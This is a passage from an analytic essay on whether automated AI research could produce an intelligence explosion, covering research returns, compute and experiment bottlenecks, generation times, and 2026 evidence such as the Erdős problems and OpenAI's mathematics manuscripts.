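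Capability seems to pass this test more easily. Tadepalli infers the share of automated tasks from METR's time horizons and how long people take to complete METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon automates an estimated 60% or so of the work that only people could do before. This gives returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that METR's tasks represent the work of AI research, and that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer.

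Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that it grows about 2.5-fold a year, based on estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed result has fallen. Research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year by Tadepalli's estimate. The ratio of the two growth rates gives returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew all the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws.

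The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for each quantity, so it is not the probability of an explosion, as Tadepalli points out. The estimate for efficiency also comes from simply dividing growth rates, the method that went wrong for chess, and it counts only people as research input. If extra computation for experiments had made total input grow fourfold a year instead of 2.4-fold, returns would be about 0.66. The most useful result may be that nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, which AI companies could measure much better than outsiders can.

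Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress would accelerate without more staff or computing power if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own, and they think it has been rising recently. Their estimate is compatible with Tadepalli's result because his concerns what would happen as automation continues, but both rest on rough data.

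### Several loops at once

AI researchers could improve other things besides software, and the returns from different loops add up. Suppose the same AI researchers work on software with returns of 0.7 and on chips with returns of 0.4. Neither loop would accelerate alone. But each 1% increase in research input eventually raises software efficiency by 0.7% and computing speed by 0.4%, and together these raise research input by 1.1%, more than the original 1%.

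In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the general condition for explosive growth in a network of fields. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years, though this timing depends on recent trends in AI continuing. They find that tasks AI can't yet do would not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

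Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that a single feedback loop could sustain acceleration at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than the output of a model. Forethought expects the chip production loop to start last, although it is the most likely to sustain acceleration.

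### Does science advance only linearly?

Some sceptics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, think that the difficulty of research rises much faster than a power law allows. In his blog post *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) observes that the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially, while understanding has advanced at a roughly steady pace. He writes that physics did not become fifty times better between 1940 and 1990. His explanation is that the founders of a field make its most important discoveries, and each later discovery takes more effort than the one before by some constant factor.

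To support this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery had a random importance and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Each researcher in turn had 100 units of effort to spend on the combination of remaining discoveries with the highest total importance. On average, the first researcher's discoveries totalled 801 points of importance, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

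These figures don't fall by a constant factor, as they would in the exponential decline Chollet describes: the second is 39% of the first, and the third is 79% of the second. In a model like his, the total importance of the discoveries made should grow roughly as the square root of total effort until about two-thirds of the available importance has been found. That rule predicts 816, 338 and 259 points for the first three researchers, close to his results. Under this or any other power law, exponentially growing effort would still make total importance grow exponentially. Progress in his simulated field ends because there are only 100 discoveries to make, and he acknowledges that an infinite supply would change the result.

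His model of a self-improving AI has the same weakness. He assumes that each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, so their total value can never exceed a fixed limit, however quickly they arrive. He allows that progress might be exponential for a while before it fades. He also expects new fields to open up, but treats them as another limited pool that researchers gradually use up.

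Chollet may be right that scientific understanding progresses steadily, even if his model is wrong. But this is compatible with exponential progress in technology, because the knowledge behind exponentially faster computers can grow linearly, as Moravec's choice of units showed. Chollet notes that computers became a million times faster after 1960 while knowledge of computer science became only a few times broader. The feedback loop depends on how much that knowledge improves the speed and efficiency of research, so an insight that doubles the efficiency of AI matters just as much whether or not historians consider it major.

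In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh likewise argues that shrinking improvements could keep an AI below a fixed limit. He also cites the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, in which scientists need more specialised knowledge for each step as they go deeper into a natural system. Walsh is confident that machines will surpass people, and in 2016 he expected this within 30 or 40 years, but he argues that it need not lead to runaway growth. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad also gives the rising difficulty of research as a reason to doubt such growth.

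One of the strongest arguments, in Walsh's view, is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He pointed out that deep learning programs had become much better at recognising speech and images, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. That has since changed. Ord lists cases in which AI found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and ran experiments to improve AI systems. These examples show that the loop exists, but not that its returns are above 1.

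### Were the researchers the problem?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky replies that all the historical evidence on returns comes from research by human brains, which stayed the same while the problems became harder, so this evidence can't show what happens when the researchers improve along with their results.

The equation L = VA already includes part of this reply, since it treats every gain in efficiency as an addition to the research workforce. This doesn't guarantee an explosion, because AI research would still slow down on fixed hardware if it had the returns that Bloom and his co-authors found for the whole economy. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if better minds are worth more than an equivalent number of additional ones, or if the next idea is easier for them to find than it would be for people.

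Researchers who work with these equations disagree about whether a model based on efficiency alone understates or overstates the chance of an explosion. Ord regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. Tadepalli thinks it can overstate the chance, because it assumes that huge numbers of limited AIs can make up for abilities that none of them has. Both can be right at different stages. If some ideas are beyond any number of weaker minds, more copies would achieve little until AI could have those ideas, and past returns would be a poor guide to what happened afterwards.

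## Can computation replace experiments and waiting time?

More copies and better minds both supply thinking, but research also needs experiments, data and time. Testing a new AI training method takes computation, because a company has to train models with it, and testing a new drug on patients takes years. These needs could limit the loop between knowledge and computation, because extra thinking may achieve little if the number of experiments stays the same, and each round of improvement takes some time even if every input is plentiful.

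### When thinking is plentiful and experiments are not

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to experiments and researchers respond by running 2% more experiments per worker, σ is 2. Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other.

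Let L be research labour, E the number of experiments, and R the research effort they produce together, all equal to 1 at the start. If both inputs have equal weight, the standard formula is

R = ((E^ρ + L^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

For σ = 1, the formula becomes R = √(EL). The table shows R when AI increases labour but the number of experiments stays at 1.

| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
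|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

A hundredfold increase in labour produces 30 times as much research effort if substitution is easy (σ = 2), but slightly less than twice as much if it is poor (σ = 0.5). The bottom row also describes a one-year project with six months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over six months, 99% of which is spent waiting.

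Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, producing goods and ideas requires many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If σ is below 1, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however good machines become at the others. The model builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slow sectors grows.

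The slowest input sets the pace of research, but that input can still grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If thinking were unlimited and research effort grew only as fast as the computation available for experiments, the bottleneck would prevent a runaway loop, but research effort could still grow exponentially at that rate.

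A bottleneck can also be inside the software. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even reducing its computation to zero would only double the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the part that AI doesn't improve.

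The same can happen in software development. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and everything else, such as deciding what to build, takes as long as before. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, a company can publish only 30% more releases. Even instant coding would raise the number by only 56%.

### Would computation for experiments stop an explosion?

A forecast without bottlenecks shows most clearly how much they matter for AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume that AI does all the research and that returns to research are 1.2 to 1.9. If those returns lasted and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

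Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, objected that the computation needed for experiments would probably limit the acceleration. They had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and equal weights, even unlimited AI labour could make research only about five times as productive, so a tenfold acceleration on fixed hardware would be impossible.

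Tom Davidson replied to this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research, for several reasons:

- **Range.** Studies of σ usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. An explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- **Time to adjust.** Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research within days or weeks.
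- **Better researchers.** The studies count additional workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. The median guess was sixfold.
- **Several routes.** Progress could come from smaller experiments, better-designed ones, or better software around existing models. It would be enough for one of these routes to avoid the bottleneck.

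Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, this allows research to become at least 32 times faster. He also thinks a maximum speedup of less than ten times is implausible, because researchers could make better use of their computation in so many ways.

But the ceiling also depends on the weights. If experiments have a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 for σ = 0.83, and from 5.0 to 2.6 for σ = 0.7. Two-thirds is close to the share of research spending that AI companies devote to computation, according to an estimate discussed below. Davidson's range for σ may therefore imply a lower ceiling than he considers plausible.

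### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. They first worked out what an explosion on fixed hardware would require. If σ is above 1, returns to research, λ/β, must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, the returns multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

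Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in the relative price of labour and computation with changes in research computation per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computation.

They then replaced the count of operations with a count of experiments close in size to the largest models. This gave an estimate of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace these experiments at all.

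The two results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments nearly as large became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their money on these experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

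Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computation used to train models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when a company runs more of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different figure, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over the decade.

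The higher estimate is also sensitive to other choices. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate the price of computation differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would put a ceiling on research effort.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) make a simpler calculation for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimate that in recent years OpenAI's computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency grew threefold. They give computation a weight of about two-thirds, based on its estimated share of research spending. With that weighting, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, and returns to research are about 0.96.

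That figure applies when labour and computation grow together. If σ is 1 and only AI labour grows, labour's weight of one-third reduces the returns to about 0.32. Even the top of the range for language models would fall from 3.21 to 1.07. An explosion on fixed hardware would then be unlikely, even though the formula has no ceiling. Tadepalli found that both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of random draws, but that calculation leaves out this bottleneck.

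### Do the experiments have to be large?

Better software can also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments with such models, and twice as many AI researchers, on the same chips. This doubles both inputs in the formula above, which doubles research effort whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion is again that returns exceed 1, without the cut to one-third.

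The disagreement is therefore mainly about how large the experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, better software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If they have to test each idea at close to the size of the latest model, the number of experiments they can run on those chips stays fixed, because better software makes the experiments and the final training run more efficient by the same factor.

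Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computation. The number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, yet software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the idea that progress strictly requires such experiments, but weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because companies kept increasing their computation throughout. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for frontier models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If some improvements work only at large scale, software progress would slow once computation stopped growing.

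Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do this. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in ever larger models. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Such tests could settle more than another estimate from company accounts, although only a few companies could afford them at the largest scale.

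Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite this bottleneck at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computation in less than a year, without new hardware. Effective computation counts efficiency gains as extra computation. He expects the bottleneck to have little effect at first and to matter more after several orders of magnitude of progress.

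Data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from automatic checks of their own attempts. Forethought argues in a separate post that software progress includes learning the same abilities from less data, so an explosion would not need data to grow at the same pace. This is a good reason to think AI could learn faster from existing data, but a better learning method can't recover facts about the world that nobody has observed.

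### How long does each round take?

Even unlimited computation would not make improvement instantaneous, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time. Most models of an intelligence explosion omit this delay, so in them every small gain immediately speeds up the research that leads to the next one.

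He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are so short that a continuous equation works well enough. But a round of AI research can take months or years, so a model of it has to account for the steps.

Let A₀ be the starting capability, Aₙ the capability after n rounds and Tₙ the length of round n. If f(A) is the gain from a round that starts at capability A, then

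Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

and the first n rounds take T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ. Every round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite after any finite number of rounds. It can pass every finite level before a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date.

Ord states the result as a theorem. The model has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
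- Capability grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

Yudkowsky's rounds of 2, 1, 1/2, ... years meet both conditions, since their lengths add up to four years and computers double in speed in each round. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... years would not produce a singularity, even if each multiplied capability by 2^A, because their total length grows without limit.

Tiny gains, on the other hand, can be enough to make capability infinite in a finite time. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, all the rounds together take about 101 years, but the total gain is infinite because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. This is the discrete counterpart of the convergence test for continuous loops.

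A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, however large the gains. If no round can take less than two weeks, at most 26 rounds fit into a year. For example, a loop with f(A) = A² has a singularity in continuous time, but grows only double-exponentially with rounds of fixed length. Ord finds the same limit in continuous equations where the rate of progress depends on capability a fixed time earlier.

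### An explosion with a two-week minimum

Suppose every round doubles capability. The first round takes 26 weeks, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but never less than two weeks.

| Round | Length in weeks | Weeks since the start | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 39 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 45.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 48.75 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 50.75 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 52.75 | 64 |

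Capability reaches 16 times its starting level after about 49 weeks. The next round would take 1.625 weeks without the minimum, but the minimum makes it and every later round take two weeks. Growth is then exponential again, at 26 doublings a year instead of the original two.

Without the minimum, the rounds would add up to 52 weeks, and capability would become infinite at that point. With the minimum, capability has risen only 32-fold by then. This may not reassure people living through it, because capability has risen about two billionfold after 104 weeks.

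The outcome depends heavily on the minimum length of a round. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can currently take three months or more. If a round could not take less than 13 weeks, the same loop would settle at four doublings a year, only twice its original rate. Capability would then grow 16-fold a year, compared with 67 million-fold if the minimum were two weeks.

The steady growth at the end also depends on every round bringing the same percentage gain. If new ideas become harder to find and each round adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If the percentage gain keeps rising, growth stays superexponential, but still without a singularity.

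Ord thinks a period of faster exponential growth is quite plausible. In his scenario, progress starts at the pace of human research and grows superexponentially only as long as AI keeps shortening the rounds. It then settles at a new exponential rate set by the machines and finally levels off.

Doubling times alone can't show how close the rounds are to their minimum length. Suppose every round takes 26 weeks, but the first multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The average doubling times are 26, 13, 6.5 and 3.25 weeks, the same as in the first four rows of the table. Yet if this pattern continued, there would never be a singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

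### How short can a round become?

Generation times vary greatly between kinds of improvement. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. An AI could repeat the short rounds many times, but they improve only a small part of the system. Improvements to the software around a model are likely to run out if the model itself stays the same.

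Companies can shorten the longer rounds by improving an existing model after its main training instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given ability sooner. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how much they can help. More efficient training also lets companies train a better model in the same time, and competition may push them to do that instead of finishing sooner.

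Running experiments in parallel lets a laboratory learn more in each round, but it doesn't shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a laboratory wants to test 1,000 compounds for one week each. Testing them one after another would take about 19 years, but with enough equipment the laboratory could test them all in a week. If each of ten week-long tests depends on the result of the previous one, however, they take ten weeks no matter how much equipment there is.

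Better design can reduce the number of experiments. If one in a hundred ideas works, researchers need to test a hundred on average to find a good one. If better judgement raises that to one in ten, they need to test only ten. But even if every idea they chose worked, they would still have to test each one to confirm it, so in this example the number of tests per success can fall at most a hundredfold.

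### In which sciences can thinking replace waiting?

Simulation can remove the wait for experimental results when researchers know the relevant rules and can calculate their consequences quickly enough. This works best in mathematics and programming, where testing a proof or program is itself a computation, so faster computers speed up the testing as well as the reasoning.

Much of AI research is similar, since training a small model is also a computation. Forethought gives the extreme case of an unlimited number of AIs that run an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, without a separate computer. Nobody would do this in practice, and it would save no computation if the AIs themselves ran on computers, but it shows that such an experiment requires no contact with the outside world.

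In engineering and chemistry, simulation can replace some tests but not all. Engineers can simulate a chip before they make it, and chemists can rule out unpromising compounds by calculation, but somebody still has to make the chip or compound and test whether it works. Chan and colleagues add that new technologies may need supply chains for specialised materials, which also take time to build.

Simulation helps least where researchers don't yet know the rules. A simulated particle collision contains only the physics programmed into it, so researchers need real collisions to find out whether that physics is wrong. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect progress to rely more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

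Some medical questions also take a minimum time to answer. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Enrolling more patients makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the wait. Doctors can sometimes use an early sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but first they need evidence that it predicts survival, which may take another long study.

If thinking comes to require far fewer resources, the effect of these differences on the growth of knowledge again depends on what W counts. Theorems and programs would soon make up almost all new results, and the total number of results could keep growing exponentially. The number of proven treatments would still depend on how quickly doctors can run trials.

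## What do measurements show up to 2026?

Nobody can measure knowledge directly, so researchers use stand-ins such as paper counts, productivity, test scores and solved problems. These measures have grown at very different rates, and each leaves out something that matters for the loop between knowledge and computation.

### What the usual measures count

Papers are the easiest to count. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz (2021) estimated that the number of publications has grown by about 4.1% a year in the long run, doubling every 17 years. But papers contain different amounts of knowledge. Authors can divide one result among three papers, and a count gives wrong papers the same weight as correct ones.

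Paper counts will be an even worse measure of knowledge once machines can write papers easily. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that one family can include several proofs of the same result. Counting manuscripts therefore gives almost twice as many results as counting families.

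Productivity statistics include knowledge only when it changes what people produce. A proof that nobody applies doesn't raise productivity, and a useful discovery may take decades to do so. Productivity can also rise without new knowledge, for example when slower companies copy the methods of the best ones.

AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks usually scored by the percentage a system completes. Such a score cannot exceed 100%, so the curve eventually flattens even if systems keep improving. Ord points out that researchers also have no agreed way to combine scores for different abilities into one number. He mentions Chollet's view that intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently. By that definition, a system that scores higher only because it trained on more data has not become more intelligent.

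Chess ratings have no upper limit, but they cover only one game. A program's rating also rises when it runs on a faster computer, so the rating reflects both what the developers have learned and how much computation they use.

METR's time horizons cover more varied work. By its figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, and to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026. The last figure is a lower bound because, as Ord notes, METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours. Even an infinite horizon would not mean infinite intelligence, since another system might solve much harder tasks or do the same work with far less computation.

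### How much more computation has brought

AI companies spend heavily on computation because of a regularity called a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of its training computation. The exponent is about 0.05, so ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11%. A small reduction in error can make a large difference to what a model can do, so this percentage does not measure the gain in ability.

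Companies were willing to pay for the improvement because it was predictable. AI computation has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch AI.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022) studied a wider range of fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields, but linear improvements required exponential growth in computing power.

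If performance is the right measure of knowledge, W, this is the logarithmic relation between W and cumulative computation, C. Performance is probably the wrong measure for chess and Go, because ratings are already logarithms of the odds of winning. The result is harder to dismiss for weather prediction, where people care about the accuracy itself. Even there, the study measures how well computers do a known job, such as calculating tomorrow's weather, and not how much computation researchers need to discover a better method.

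Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach the same result. Cunningham and colleagues report that training a language model to the level of GPT-2 took 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019, or about 2.5 times less each year. This is one of the better measures of W, because the saving comes from what researchers have learned rather than from larger computers.

If computation for research grew 3.3-fold a year, efficiency grew roughly as the 0.8th power of that computation. Under such a power law, knowledge of this kind would grow exponentially as long as computation did. The comparison is rough because the two growth rates cover different periods, the number of researchers also grew, and gains at the level of GPT-2 may differ from gains for the largest models.

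The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. Computation grows 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency 2.5-fold, so effective computation grows about eightfold a year, or three doublings. Each doubling has therefore come with a gain of about five points, as if capability grew with the logarithm of effective computation.

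However, the choice of scale can produce this straight line. Epoch AI builds the index so that each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by about the same factor, much as Elo points do in chess. The index can therefore grow linearly while the odds grow exponentially, and neither is a natural measure of knowledge.

How much each point contributes to research matters more for the loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point makes AI research 9% more productive, so 15 points would make it 3.6 times as productive. At their threshold of 15% per point, they would make it eight times as productive. In both cases, research productivity would grow exponentially even though the index followed a straight line.

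### Unsolved problems on a fixed budget

Unsolved mathematical problems are a more direct test, because a solution is new knowledge. The cost of each attempt is also a rough measure of the computation it used.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of 1,217 Erdős problems, selected them from the 652 still unsolved. He chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

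An AI system must prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom calculate in *FrontierMath Erdős* that at this success rate a solution costs about $10,000, which they think may be modest for an important open problem. Their figure includes the cost of failed attempts, which companies usually leave out when they announce successes.

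They also made less systematic attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
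| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five at each, and all failed. It solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others, so success seems to depend more on the problem than on luck. Repeating attempts would therefore be an inefficient way to gain knowledge.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and produced five solutions instead of two. This would fit W growing roughly as C^0.4. But the experiment was not designed to measure that exponent, and some of the money was spent solving the same problems again. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest systematically testing how the number of solutions grows with the budget, which would provide much better evidence.

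The number of solved problems soon rose much further, to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI released many of these solutions in October, and a newer, unreleased model had produced them. A relation between knowledge and computation estimated from one model can therefore go out of date within weeks, because a better model can get more results from the same computation.

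The requirement to use Lean probably makes the scores too low. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result missing from Lean's library. A model can therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before writing the formal proof.

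A formal proof may still be hard for people to use. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have this property, and the largest is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set could not be smaller than this by more than a constant factor. Astra proved that it can be much smaller if n is large enough, but the proof doesn't indicate how large n must be.

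Bloom found the argument more natural after rewriting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have not yet properly digested these proofs. If W counts results that people can build on, checking a proof by computer is only part of the work, though machines doing the research may be able to use a checked theorem immediately.

The test also measures only how well AI solves problems that somebody else has posed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi makes a related point about one of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August, the existence of nonsofic groups. Publicly available models also proved this result after the announcement, so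 they may have been able to do it already and only needed someone to ask the right question.

### What are OpenAI's 722 manuscripts worth?

OpenAI's October release is far larger than the set of 68 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

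The success rate can't be calculated by dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems, which gives about 9%, because one family may cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct solutions that it found uninteresting. The time per result is also unclear, because the published figure of three hours may not include failures. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it needed about 32 hours for each family of results, more than ten times the published figure. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem, so outsiders can't settle this.

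Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. Many have a Lean version, and OpenAI acknowledges that the rest may contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the final share with errors could be much higher because careful review takes months or years.

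News reports disagree about whether OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. Engadget writes that it did, but International Business Times says the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, since the Free Press Journal also describes the results as not independently verified. Engadget quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who doubts OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. He advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model to reproduce the work.

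Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is the one people wanted. For the ten results in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. The 68 Erdős problems avoid most of this difficulty, because Bloom had chosen them and their formal statements existed before OpenAI published its solutions. For the same reason, they are probably the best evidence that the October release contains important results, though they are only a small part of it.

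Earlier announcements give some reason for caution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature, which was useful but added nothing new to knowledge. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described the August results as solving or substantially advancing long-standing open problems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on this reporting bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

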